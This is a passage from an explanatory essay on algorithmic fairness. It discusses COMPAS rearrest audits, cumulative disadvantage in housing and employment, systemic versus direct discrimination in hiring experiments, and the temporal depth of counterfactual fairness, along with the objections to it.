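Under the first rule, the groups' rearrest rates differ by five points at the same score, although changing a defendant's race would not change their chance of rearrest. Under the second, the groups have equal rates, but each Black defendant's chance of rearrest is five points higher than it would be if they were white. A comparison within a score band can therefore show a disparity when there is no counterfactual gap, and can fail to show a gap that exists.

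For the same reason, even if the groups' survival curves in the medium and high bands were equal, individual Black defendants might still face a higher chance of rearrest because of their race. In the low band, the counterfactual gap could be larger or smaller than the 25 percent difference in rates. If heavier policing had inflated Black defendants' scores, as in the table, the comparison between groups would understate that gap.

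### Problems with the Broward data

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that the COMPAS data are a poor benchmark for fairness methods. Several of the problems it describes also affect a study of when rearrests happen.

The two-year follow-up includes arrests made after the original case had closed. The score was produced before trial, but by the time of a later arrest, a court may have dismissed the case, imposed a fine or put the defendant on probation. If courts sentenced low-risk Black and white defendants differently, rearrest rates might start to diverge when cases closed. The disparity would then really have grown, but because of a second official decision rather than worsening housing or employment.

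Rearrest data also depend on whom judges release, because a defendant can be rearrested only after release. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges may depart from the software's predictions more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If judges released only the safest Black defendants but a wider range of white defendants with the same scores, the data would understate any disparity. The study measures time from each person's first release, which gives everyone a comparable starting point but does not correct for judges' decisions about whom to release.

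Records of race are also unreliable. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that officers recorded race inconsistently in criminal justice data for everyone except people they labelled Black. COMPAS treats Hispanic as a race, although official statistics usually treat it as an ethnicity. Random mistakes in these labels would tend to make the groups look more alike.

The most serious problem is again that the data record arrests rather than offences. Bao and colleagues report that even arrests for violent crime, which some researchers had proposed as an unbiased measure of offending, vary with race. They also quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but that a white man with three arrests was "really bad news". Policing can therefore affect both the initial score and the rearrests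 that researchers later count.

Some studies supplement arrest records by asking people about their own offending. Self-reports have errors too, but they can help separate a difference in behaviour from a difference in policing.

The error that Barenstein found in ProPublica's two-year file would especially distort a study of timing, because a survival analysis of that file would exaggerate early rearrests. The larger dataset that Han and colleagues used avoids this problem. Barenstein also noticed an unexplained drop in assessments in June and July 2013, which was already present in the county's data. The drop probably does little harm, because the people assessed in those months resembled the others, except that they had waited somewhat longer between arrest and assessment.

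### What would a better audit need?

The power of a log-rank test depends mainly on the number of rearrests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given hazard ratio, an audit needs roughly

$$D = \frac{(z^{*} + 0.84)^2}{p\,(1-p)\,(\ln \text{HR})^2}$$

rearrests, where $z^{*}$ is the threshold for significance. With groups of equal size and the study's corrected threshold of 2.83, this is about 1,080 rearrests for a ratio of 1.25 and 5,930 for a ratio of 1.1. The next table converts these figures into numbers of low-risk defendants, using the white rearrest rates from the illustration.

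| Follow-up | Defendants needed for a ratio of 1.25 | Defendants needed for a ratio of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35,000 | 205,000 |
| 9 months | 12,000 | 70,000 |
| 24 months | 4,900 | 28,000 |

The Broward low band had 4,541 defendants, which is nearly enough to detect a ratio of 1.25 after two years but far too few after three months. Censoring raises the number needed. Auditors who choose a single follow-up period in advance can use the ordinary threshold of 1.96, and then need only about 630 rearrests to detect a ratio of 1.25.

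Showing that a disparity has grown takes more data. Suppose the hazard ratio is 1 until half of the rearrests have happened and 1.25 after that. An audit needs about 2,520 rearrests, or roughly 12,000 low-risk defendants followed for two years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change.

Auditors who want to call a system fair in the short term need to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate. If they would accept a hazard ratio between 0.91 and 1.1, they need about 1,700 rearrests for the 95 percent confidence interval to fit inside that range, even if the estimate is exactly 1. To see that many rearrests in three months, they would have to follow about 61,000 defendants.

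Larger samples cannot make up for missing measurements. To separate the possible causes, an audit would need the exact score, the judge's decision, the date the case closed and any conditions of supervision. It would also need dated records of housing, employment and police activity, and ideally self-reported offending. Estimating the counterfactual gap would also require a causal model of how race affected each person's record before the assessment.

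Interviews at release and every three months afterwards could show whether a person lost their job before a new arrest or because of it. A survey at the end of two years might find that people who had been rearrested were more often unemployed, but it could not show whether the job loss or the arrest came first.

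## How do disadvantages in housing, work and support build on one another?

Someone who loses a job may fall behind on the rent, and someone without a home will find it harder to get another job. Sociologists call such a sequence cumulative disadvantage. In the first version of their study, Han and colleagues suggested that something like it explained the rearrest gap among low-risk defendants, but they had no housing or work records to test the idea. Other researchers have tested parts of the sequence, usually one link at a time.

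### Adding up and feeding back

The idea comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who observed that well-known scientists get more recognition than little-known ones for similar achievements. That recognition attracts resources, which help the well-known scientists get further ahead. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which whoever has much receives more. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, describe a popular version that covers a whole life. A good education leads to a good job, which leads to better health and a better pension, and these lead to higher savings. People who start badly get the opposite result at each step.

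The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) applied this thinking to race in the United States. Discrimination can have later effects within one area of life, such as schooling. Among pupils in Charlotte, North Carolina, who scored in the top tenth in second grade, white pupils were about four times as likely as Black pupils to be in the highest English track by eighth grade. The effects can also pass from parents to children, or from one area of life to another, as when a landlord's refusal leaves a family far from jobs. The council called its chapter on these effects "quite speculative", because hardly anyone had measured an act of discrimination and then traced its effects over time.

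The council also distinguished separate incidents, whose effects simply add up, from feedback, in which one incident makes the next more likely. For example, a person whom employers keep turning away may stop paying for training, and the resulting lack of skills then seems to confirm the employers' prejudice. In the gap recursion, separate incidents belong in $c$, while feedback raises the factor that multiplies the existing gap.

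Bask and Bask propose a measure that isolates this factor. Take two people in almost the same position and ask how fast the small difference between them grows or shrinks. The average growth rate, on a logarithmic scale, is the Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$. In the one-equation model of lending,

$$\lambda = \ln(r + bk)$$

which is $-0.11$ under fair decisions, $-0.02$ under decisions that track standing, and $+0.05$ in the version where the gap compounds. The constant $c$ does not appear. A gap can therefore grow from nothing to 50, as it did under decisions that track standing, while $\lambda$ stays negative throughout.

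One person's decline is different from a widening gap between two people. If one person's income falls from 30 to 20 and another's from 20 to 15, both have suffered cumulative disadvantage, but the gap between them has halved. So evidence that one setback leads to another does not by itself show that the gap between groups is widening.

*Tracing the Economic Impact of Cumulative Discrimination* (Blank, 2005) cites figures that illustrate how disadvantage can accumulate across generations. Sons of low-income Black fathers had a 63 percent chance of staying in the bottom quarter of incomes, compared with 32 percent for sons of low-income white fathers. If these chances held in every generation and depended only on the father's position, 40 percent of the Black families would have both a son and a grandson in the bottom quarter, compared with 10 percent of the white families. The ratio between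 the two groups would rise from about two to about four, even though the odds facing each generation stay the same.

### Why life histories are not enough

Studies that follow people for years usually find that early setbacks predict later ones. *Childhood Adversity and Trajectories of Disadvantage Through Adulthood*, for instance, a study of a Stockholm birth cohort, links adversity in childhood to disadvantage in adult life. This pattern doesn't establish that disadvantage builds on itself, because something lasting, such as poor health or a bad neighbourhood, could have caused both the early setbacks and the later ones.

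Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, prove that no amount of data on outcomes alone can settle this. Their simplest example is an urn that contains one black ball and one red ball. Drawing black counts as a success. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so each success makes the next more likely. The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw and 2/3 after one success, so the chance of two successes in a row is

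$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

In the second model, each person has a fixed chance of success, $p$, regardless of what happens to them. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, the chance that a randomly chosen person succeeds twice is the average of $p^2$, which is also 1/3. The two models also give the same probability for every longer sequence. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that for any model based on fixed differences between people, there is a model based only on past events that produces exactly the same records. The reverse is also true, provided the effect of the fixed difference may change over time.

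An experiment can distinguish the two models. Suppose a researcher decides by coin toss who succeeds on the first draw. In the urn model, those who succeed then have a 2/3 chance of succeeding on the second draw, and the others have a 1/3 chance. If each person's chance is fixed, the coin toss doesn't affect the second draw, and both groups succeed half the time. Observing people for longer without randomizing the first draw would not reveal this difference.

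The National Research Council reports that Black and white graduates start on similar wages, but that their wages diverge in the years after college. This finding has the same problem. Employers' discrimination may have accumulated, or the graduates may have differed from the start in ways that took time to affect their pay. The council says only that the pattern is consistent with cumulative discrimination.

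### Fair treatment of unfair files

Economists usually look for discrimination by comparing how an employer treats two applicants with the same file. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) call any difference in how the two are treated direct discrimination. Systemic discrimination, their second kind, arises when someone else's direct discrimination has already changed the files. In a 2022 draft, Bohren and colleagues gave the example of police whose discrimination creates more criminal records among Black people. An employer who treats all records alike will then reject more Black applicants than equally qualified white ones.

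To measure the two kinds, let $h_{bw}$ be the share of applicants who would get a callback if the employer applied its rule for Black applicants to the files of white applicants. The first letter stands for the rule and the second for the files. Then

$$\underbrace{h_{ww} - h_{bb}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(h_{ww} - h_{bw})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(h_{bw} - h_{bb})}_{\text{systemic}}$$

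The direct part changes the rule and keeps the files. The systemic part changes the files and keeps the rule.

All these comparisons match people who have the same qualifications at a starting point that the researcher must choose. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this choice with an invented example about cancer screening. A nurse records each patient's medical history, and a doctor uses the notes to decide whether to recommend a test. One economist compares patients with identical notes and finds that the doctor recommends the test slightly less often to white patients. Another sends in patients who tell the nurse identical histories and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, who are more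 likely to know which diseases their parents had. All three findings are correct, and they differ because each economist starts the comparison at a different point in the process.

Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness covers both direct and systemic discrimination, because switching the protected attribute also changes the parts of a person's file that it influences. The popular restatement keeps the rest of the file the same, so it tests only for direct discrimination.

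Systemic discrimination is easier to correct for when it has distorted a person's record than when it has changed what the person can do. Bohren and colleagues note that Black defendants are less likely to have a clean record than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct before trial. A judge who allows for this when reading records will make more accurate decisions, like the insurer who took race into account when judging drivers of red cars. But if discrimination has denied some applicants training, an employer who corrects for that will sometimes hire the less productive applicant, and so is in the same position as the bank whose borrowers really do repay less.

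A credit file can also be uninformative without being biased in either direction. If lenders have refused someone before, that person has had fewer chances to prove that they repay. Adding points to the score does not help, because nobody knows which people with thin files deserve the points, so the lender has to collect better information.

### Two rounds of hiring

Bohren and colleagues tested their method by sending fictitious applications to American automotive firms. They varied whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or white, and whether the applicant had one previous job in the same line of work.

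| Callback rate | White name | Black name | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

Experience more than doubled the callback rate for Black applicants and closed two thirds of the gap. But the firms discriminated most against Black applicants without experience, who first have to get a job that provides it.

How much this matters depends on the number of local openings. Bohren and colleagues counted online vacancies and found a median of eight. The 107 hiring managers they surveyed estimated that a callback leads to a job offer 55 percent of the time for applicants without experience and 71 percent for those with it, with little difference by race. The following table is a rough calculation from these figures. It assumes everyone applies once to every opening in the first round, and it measures discrimination by the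 gap in job offers per application in the second round.

| Local openings | White applicants with experience | Black applicants with experience | Direct (points) | Systemic (points) | Systemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 6.3 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 5 | 53% | 31% | 4.7 | 2.6 | 36% |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 43% |
| 18 | 93% | 74% | 3.1 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 50 | over 99% | 98% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 9% |

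With a single opening, hardly anyone gains experience, so the second employer can pass on little of the first employer's discrimination. With 50 openings, nearly everyone finds a first job eventually. Systemic discrimination matters most when the number of openings is in between. Bohren and colleagues report the same pattern, and conclude that at the median number of openings, the usual audit misses nearly half of total discrimination because it looks only for direct discrimination.

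The split depends on which group's benefit from experience is used to value it. The table uses the benefit to Black applicants, which is larger. Using the benefit to white applicants would lower the systemic share at eight openings from 43 to 28 percent but leave the total unchanged.

Bohren and colleagues fairly describe the experiment in the published abstract as showing how discrimination "can accumulate" over several rounds, but the gap did not compound. White applicants were 6.8 points more likely to get an offer from each application in the first round, and the total gap was 7.0 points in the second, which had eight openings. The relative gap shrank, with white applicants getting 1.9 times as many offers per application in the first round and about 1.6 times as many in the second. The effect of early discrimination lasted into the second round, but direct discrimination against experienced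 applicants was smaller, which roughly offset it.

The automotive firms were not typical, so these numbers may not apply to other employers. Bohren and colleagues picked them because an earlier and much larger audit by Patrick Kline and colleagues had found the biggest racial gaps there. In that audit, the most discriminating companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could say with high confidence that 23 individual companies discriminated. When discrimination is this concentrated, a Black applicant's career depends partly on which employers are nearby.

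The other result suggests that the table understates the problem. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback* combines 12 experiments that followed applicants through to a job offer. In these experiments, employers discriminated further after the callback. The hiring managers in the automotive study reported otherwise in a survey. If the experiments are a better guide than the survey, fewer Black applicants get the first job than the table assumes, and the gap in experience is larger.

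The second experiment by Bohren and colleagues concerned letters of recommendation. Earlier research had found that referees describe men as independent leaders and women as diligent and communicative, even when their qualifications are similar. Because large language models reproduce these differences, the researchers used one to write letters for identical CVs. They then showed the applications to 296 managers who hire for technical jobs.

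The managers treated a man's name and a woman's name about equally when both came with the same reference letter, written for a man. When the woman's application came with a letter written for a woman, they were less inclined to hire her (by about 0.27 standard deviations) and proposed a lower wage (by about 0.43 standard deviations). A conventional audit, which changes only the name, would have found no discrimination against women. The experiment shows that managers respond to the wording, but how much human referees' letters disadvantage women in practice depends on how closely they resemble the ones the model wrote.

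### From one part of life to another

Both experiments cover only hiring. The broader claim about people leaving custody is that where they live affects whether they work, their record affects who employs them, and losing work makes them lose their home and the people who might help.

Moving to Opportunity, a large randomised experiment, is the best available test of whether where people live affects their work. The US housing department held a lottery for families in public housing and helped the winners move to low-poverty neighbourhoods. Early results, summarised by the National Research Council, showed higher employment and income among those who moved, as well as better health and less exposure to violence. Later follow-ups found no effect on the adults' employment or earnings, but moving raised the adult earnings of those who had been young children at the time, an effect that took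 more than a decade to appear.

Other research on where people live is correlational. Low-skilled nonwhite workers who live far from suitable jobs have longer commutes, lower wages and less work. Distance may cause this, but people with good jobs can also afford to live closer to them. The council cites studies of firms that moved, which found that the location of jobs affects where people live. Cause and effect probably run both ways, as a feedback loop requires, but nobody in this literature has measured both directions for the same people.

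A criminal record clearly reduces an applicant's chances of a callback. Researchers have shown this by sending employers otherwise equal applications with and without a conviction. The longer-term damage is harder to establish. The council reports that people who spent longer in custody as juveniles had less stable jobs later, even after researchers adjusted for earlier offending and heavy drinking. This doesn't show that custody caused the instability, because judges may have given longer terms to young people who were already in more trouble than the records showed.

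Losing a job can lead to eviction and then homelessness. The evidence is strongest for the link between eviction and homelessness. *Housing the Homeless* (Cohen, 2021) cites several studies which found that eviction causes a large and lasting rise in the risk of homelessness. How often job loss leads to eviction is a separate question. Homelessness is also linked to arrest. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) reports that 10 percent of people in local American jails had been homeless in the year before their arrest, compared with under 1 percent of the population. These figures don't show how much homelessness raises the risk of arrest, because an arrest can also lead to someone losing their home, and addiction or mental illness can lead to both.

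Of all these links, those through family and social ties have the weakest evidence. The National Research Council describes a theory by the criminologists Sampson and Laub, in which trouble with the law weakens a young person's ties to family, school and work, and the weaker ties lead to more trouble. The Council notes that they did not say how to test this. It also suggests that Black workers have fewer contacts who can help them find jobs, partly because employers discriminated against those contacts in the past. If so, the disadvantage could continue after the discrimination had stopped, just as $r$ carries a gap forward in the recursion.

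Researchers cannot simply infer the effects of disadvantage from those of advantage. *Diffusion of cumulative advantage* (2026), which studies wealth and health among older adults, adopts a theory in which advantages in one area create opportunities in others, but it treats advantage as more than the absence of disadvantage. For example, having savings may improve a rich person's health more than lacking them harms a poor person's.

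### Gaps that close

Some large disadvantages have faded. The National Research Council cites research finding that, within two generations of the end of the Civil War, the descendants of people enslaved in the United States had caught up in literacy and occupation with the descendants of Black people who were already free. Differences in education and skill between immigrant groups and other Americans took about four generations to close. In the recursion, these gaps had an $r$ below 1, and whatever had created them was no longer adding much.

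The comparison among Black families is informative because both groups faced similar discrimination after the war. The initial disadvantage of slavery, terrible as it was, did not leave a lasting gap between them on these measures, but this does not show that either group caught up with white Americans, who did not face the same obstacles. The council similarly notes that European immigrants overcame barriers that stayed in place for Mexican immigrants.

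A gap between groups can also change for reasons other than one disadvantage leading to another. Bayer, Charles and Derenoncourt (2025) divide the forces behind racial earnings gaps into positional ones, which change where people rank, and distributional ones, which change how much each rank pays. Suppose a typical Black worker is at the 30th percentile of earnings, and workers at that level earn 60 percent of the median. If a higher minimum wage raises this to 70 percent, the worker's shortfall drops from 40 to 30 percent, although their rank hasn't changed. When pay at the bottom falls behind, the racial gap widens even if ranks stay the same, and someone looking at a chart of average earnings could easily conclude that disadvantage was compounding.

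### What happens when people get housing?

If homelessness helps cause unemployment and crime, giving people homes should reduce both. Cohen tested this with records of single adults who sought help with homelessness in Los Angeles County in 2016 and 2017. The records covered homeless services, health care and the sheriff's department, among others.

Comparing people who got housing with people who didn't gives the wrong answer about the effect of housing, because caseworkers tend to give housing to the people with the most serious problems, who are also the most likely to return to the homelessness system. In these records, people who had received housing help were more likely to return than people who had not.

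Cohen got round this by using the fact that clients were assigned to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers placed many more people in housing than others did. In an invented example, one caseworker houses 50 percent of clients and another houses 30 percent. Of the first caseworker's clients, 36 percent return to homelessness, and of the second's, 40 percent. Since the two groups were alike at the start, the extra 20 points of housing must account for the 4-point difference in returns, and the effect of housing is

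$$\frac{40 - 36}{50 - 30} = 0.2$$

or a fall of 20 percentage points for each person whose placement depended on the caseworker.

Cohen estimated that housing assistance reduced the chance of returning to the homelessness system within 18 months by 20 percentage points, from an average of 40 percent. Returns fell even for many people whose assistance had ended, so the effect did not come only from housing people while the assistance lasted. Assistance also raised the chance that a person reported having a job by 24 percentage points, and reduced the chance of committing a crime by 80 percent relative to the average.

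These are the effects that a theory of cumulative disadvantage predicts, and the design supports a causal reading. It does depend on caseworkers affecting their clients only through housing. A caseworker who is good at finding homes may also be good at finding jobs or doctors, in which case the method credits housing with too much. Some of the estimates are also too imprecise to take at face value. The estimated fall in days spent in jail is 130 percent of the average, and nobody can spend less than no time in jail. (The average covers everyone in the records, while the estimate concerns only people whose placement hung on their caseworker, and they may have had more days in jail to lose.)

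The whole effect came from programmes that aimed to find people a permanent home. A stay in an emergency shelter did no more to reduce later homelessness than no housing. A short break from homelessness therefore does not seem enough to stop disadvantages from building on one another, at least for this group. The benefit was two to four times as large for people with the greatest needs, such as a severe disability or a long time on the streets, as for people with milder problems. This does not support the idea that housing matters most for low-risk people, which would have helped explain why the rearrest gap appeared only in the low-risk band. But need and risk of rearrest are different measures, and Cohen did not compare racial groups in these results.

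Help that works on average can still go to the wrong people. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, studied about 10,000 households in one American city's homelessness system, 27.5 percent of which returned within two years. They used a statistical model to predict how each household would have done with each available service, from short-term help with rent to permanent housing. They predicted that matching households to services differently, without adding places, would reduce returns from 2,855 to 2,611, but would make 21 percent of households more likely to return. Most of the improvement remained when they let no household's predicted chance of returning rise by more than 5 percentage points. Caseworkers had not assigned these services at random, so the predictions are less secure than Cohen's estimate.

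There is less evidence for people caught up in minor crime. Rodolfa and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, which wanted to prepare plans for treatment or other support in place of prosecution. Their model picked out the 150 people it rated most likely to face a new case or jail booking within six months, and about 70 to 80 percent of them did. The researchers assumed the plans would help and said this assumption should be tested, though they reported that earlier programmes of this kind had generally reduced time in jail without making the public less safe.

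### Who gets the help?

Agencies have far less housing than they need, so they use scores to decide who comes first. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines this practice in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Until 2020, the county scored people using a long interview about their health, drug use and other risks. Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to get a place in a housing programme, but white clients tended to score higher in the interview, so they got places more often. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, there was no direct discrimination in allocation, and any unfairness came from the scores.

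The county then replaced the interview with a model that used county records to predict whether a person would go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health problem or make repeated emergency visits in the next year. The new scores were distributed similarly among Black and white clients, and decisions followed them more closely. Both Black and white clients got more places than before, and the gap between them did not shrink.

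Part of the gap arose because some programmes give priority to veterans, disabled people or people who have been homeless for a long time, and white clients met these conditions more often. Whether that part is unfair depends on whether people who meet the conditions have greater need.

The other part came from a rule for incomplete records. If the county knew too little about someone, staff also gave them a short interview and used the higher of the two scores, so the interview could only raise a person's priority. White clients, whose records were more often incomplete, were about twice as likely to be interviewed.

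## What does the comparison mean when a whole life would have been different?

By the time someone applies for a loan, their group may have affected where they grew up, which school they attended and who hired them. Whether the lender would have made the same decision if the applicant had belonged to another group depends on when we imagine the change happening. If only the name on the application changes, the applicant keeps the same work history and credit score. If they had belonged to the other group from birth, both might be different, and they might never have applied.

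Loftus (2023), in *It's About Time*, uses "temporal depth" to mean how far back in a person's life a counterfactual departs from what actually happened. Loftus co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, and ranks its definition among the deepest.

### One applicant at three depths

Loftus's diagram has four variables:

$$A \to M \to Y \to D$$

Arrows also run directly from $A$ to $Y$ and $D$, and from $M$ to $D$. The mediator $M$ is a variable, such as a person's preparation for work, through which $A$ affects something later. $Y$ is an outcome that comes before the decision $D$, such as an exam result or a credit score. In the bank example, $Y$ was the repayment, which came after the decision.

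Here is an invented version for a loan:

$$M = 6 + U_M - 4A$$
$$Y = 40 + 3M + U_Y - 5A$$

$M$ is years of steady work and $Y$ is a credit score. $U_M$ and $U_Y$ are background factors that average zero in both groups. Belonging to group 1 reduces a person's years of work by four, because employers pass over its members. It separately lowers their credit score by five points, perhaps because lenders report its members' late payments more often. An applicant from group 1 has worked for four years and has a score of 50, so $U_M = 2$ and $U_Y = 3$.

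| When the applicant's group changes | Years of work | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| At the decision | 4 | 50 |
| After the job history, before the score | 4 | 55 |
| At birth | 8 | 67 |

Suppose the bank ignores group membership and lends to anyone with a score of at least 60. It refuses this applicant, and it would also have refused them if their group had changed at either of the two later points. But it would have given them the loan if they had belonged to group 0 from birth. The bank therefore treats the applicant fairly at the two shallower depths and unfairly at the deepest.

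The bank would have to add 5 points to the scores of group 1 to be fair at the middle depth, and 17 to be fair from birth. According to Loftus, a deeper counterfactual usually sets a stronger requirement and describes a world less like the actual one.

However, a rule can pass the test that changes the applicant's whole life and still fail the test that changes only the group recorded on the file. If the bank adds 17 points, the applicant's score becomes 67 and they get the loan. If only the recorded group were then changed, the applicant would lose the 17 points and the bank would refuse them. The bank could pass both tests by relying on information that group membership had not affected, but this file contains none.

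The conflict matters because courts tend to use the shallow comparison. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 sex discrimination ruling in which the US Supreme Court described its test as changing "one thing at a time" and seeing whether the outcome changes. Under that test, the bank's correction itself counts as discrimination.

### Swapping the name

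In the best-known shallow test, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names that sounded either Black or white. Mossé and colleagues report that CVs with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. A better CV raised callbacks more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

Employers have to be able to infer race from the names. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, describes how the researchers took names from birth records and then asked people which race they associated with each. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among Black Americans but which people did not see as Black names. A name may also suggest social class, so changing it cannot show whether an employer reacted to race or to class.

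Researchers can test a language model in the same way, by giving it one CV under several names and comparing its ratings. This test is easy to run, and it can show that the name affects the ratings. But a model that rates the CV the same under every name has passed only at the shallowest depth. It would still rate the applicant above on four years of work instead of eight. The test would also miss bias in the rest of the file, such as in the wording of the reference letters that Bohren and colleagues studied.

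A name swap is still the right test for some complaints. Weinberger points out that someone rejected for a job last week is presumably not asking whether they would have got it if they had lived their whole life as a member of another race.

### Declaring a variable legitimate

Between the two extremes lies path-specific fairness, which forbids the influence of $A$ along some causal routes and allows it along others. Kilbertus and colleagues, Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa all proposed versions of it between 2017 and 2019. Kusner and colleagues give one in a supplement to their paper. Let $L$ be the variables that someone has declared legitimate, and $l$ the values they actually have for this person. A decision is fair if

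$$P(D_{a,\,l} = d \mid x, a) = P(D_{a',\,l} = d \mid x, a)$$

for every decision $d$ and every other value $a'$. The formula switches the person's group but holds the legitimate variables at their actual values. If $L$ is empty, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues take their example from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. This gap vanished within departments, and it arose overall because more women had applied to departments that were hard to get into. Kusner and colleagues judge the overall gap acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department, in which case the choice belongs in $L$ and the university need not correct for it. They say that free will then overrides whatever cultural background led men and women to choose differently. That is a moral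 judgement, and admissions records could not confirm it.

In the loan example, declaring job history legitimate gives the middle row of the table. The bank adds 5 points to the applicant's score and still refuses the loan. Group membership lowered the score by 17 points, 12 of them through lost years of work, and the bank does not correct for those 12. Its decision is path-specifically fair, yet it passes on the full effect of what earlier employers did. This worry is realistic because the racial gap in Bohren and colleagues' hiring experiment was widest for first jobs.

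Treating job history as a legitimate factor is not necessarily wrong. An employer filling a post that needs eight years' experience has a reason to care about experience, whatever kept an applicant from getting it. But the designer should have to defend the choice, since it can determine the result before anyone looks at the data.

Path-specific rules don't always fit on a scale of depth. A bank could correct for the lost years of work but accept the 5 points that group membership takes off the score directly. This would undo an early disadvantage and leave a later one in place. The applicant's corrected score would then be 62, enough for a loan. Loftus offers temporal depth as a heuristic with exceptions.

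Researchers can also ask about depth without imagining anyone in another group. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, consider studies that estimate a racial gap after adjusting for people's economic position early in life. They argue that in some settings the result shows how much of the gap would remain if the groups had started from equal positions. In the loan model, the average gap in scores is 17 points, and 5 points would remain if both groups had the same job histories. Such a figure is useful for policy, but it describes groups and does not show how a lender should have treated a particular applicant.

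### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

An older, practical objection to these comparisons comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit". Many statisticians adopted the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Pearl complains in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that people in some circles came to treat the slogan as dogma and stopped calling race or sex a cause.

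*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) makes a different objection, which would stand even if the experiment were easy. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created American racial categories over hundreds of years. Skin colour and names are signs of those categories, but a test that compares two people who are identical except for race has to treat race as nothing more than the signs. The signs also change how people read the rest of an applicant's file. In an example from Mossé and colleagues, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, suggests something different about an applicant when the race on the file changes.

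In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise the same objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that an intervention can change one arrow without changing the others. The paper compares sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what being Catholic is, so it makes little sense to say that being Catholic causes them. In a modular diagram, "Catholic" would still be the same category with the same effects even if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturday instead of Mass on Sunday.

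They argue that sex works in a similar way. Mathematics departments attract more men, and people associate mathematics with men, and such facts are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. So they see little point in asking how Berkeley would have treated women in a world where equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, because sex would mean something else in that world.

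They also argue that discrimination is a special wrong only because of this social meaning. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, and perhaps unkindly. But earlobes don't affect where people live or what others expect of them, so the rejection would lack what makes sex discrimination serious.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. Sceptics say that races do not exist, so there is nothing to switch. Constructivists say that races are products of history and power, so nobody can vary one person's race as if it were a physical trait. The remaining view, that race is a biological attribute, would suit the method, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it as scientifically outdated.

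### How far the objection reaches

These arguments most weaken the shallow and middle comparisons, which change a person's group while holding their school or job history fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart say that counterfactual fairness in general holds such history fixed, but the original definition recalculates everything downstream of $A$. Even if a shorter work history is part of belonging to group 1 rather than an effect of it, the work history still changes when the applicant's group changes, and the score from birth is still 67. The distinction matters only for methods that try to separate the two, such as path-specific fairness.

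The Catholic example also involves changing the whole category, whereas counterfactual fairness involves changing one person. An applicant could have grown up as a man in a society where mathematics had the same associations it has now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are easy to imagine, but reply that researchers study individuals only to learn about general patterns. That is a good reply to a social scientist, but a rejected applicant is asking about their own case.

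For the shallower comparisons, the objection does show that facts alone can't determine what to hold fixed. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination. If he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Both comparisons change his sex. To choose between them, one has to decide whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex, and why the law prohibits sex discrimination.

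### The replies

Kusner and colleagues reply that changing "race" in a causal model is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even though nobody could make them all together. They think it counterproductive to deny that race is a cause, because unfairness is real only if race leads to worse treatment through some chain of events. They cite a 2014 commentary by Clark and Madelyn Glymour titled "Race and Sex Are Causes".

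This reply supports the claim that race affects people's lives, but a fair lender also needs to know by how much. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it would be very strange to say race cannot be a cause of disease, but that much more care is needed to say one group's risk would have been 20 percent lower had its members belonged to another race. The bank's 17 points are also a claim about the size of an effect, so they need the same care.

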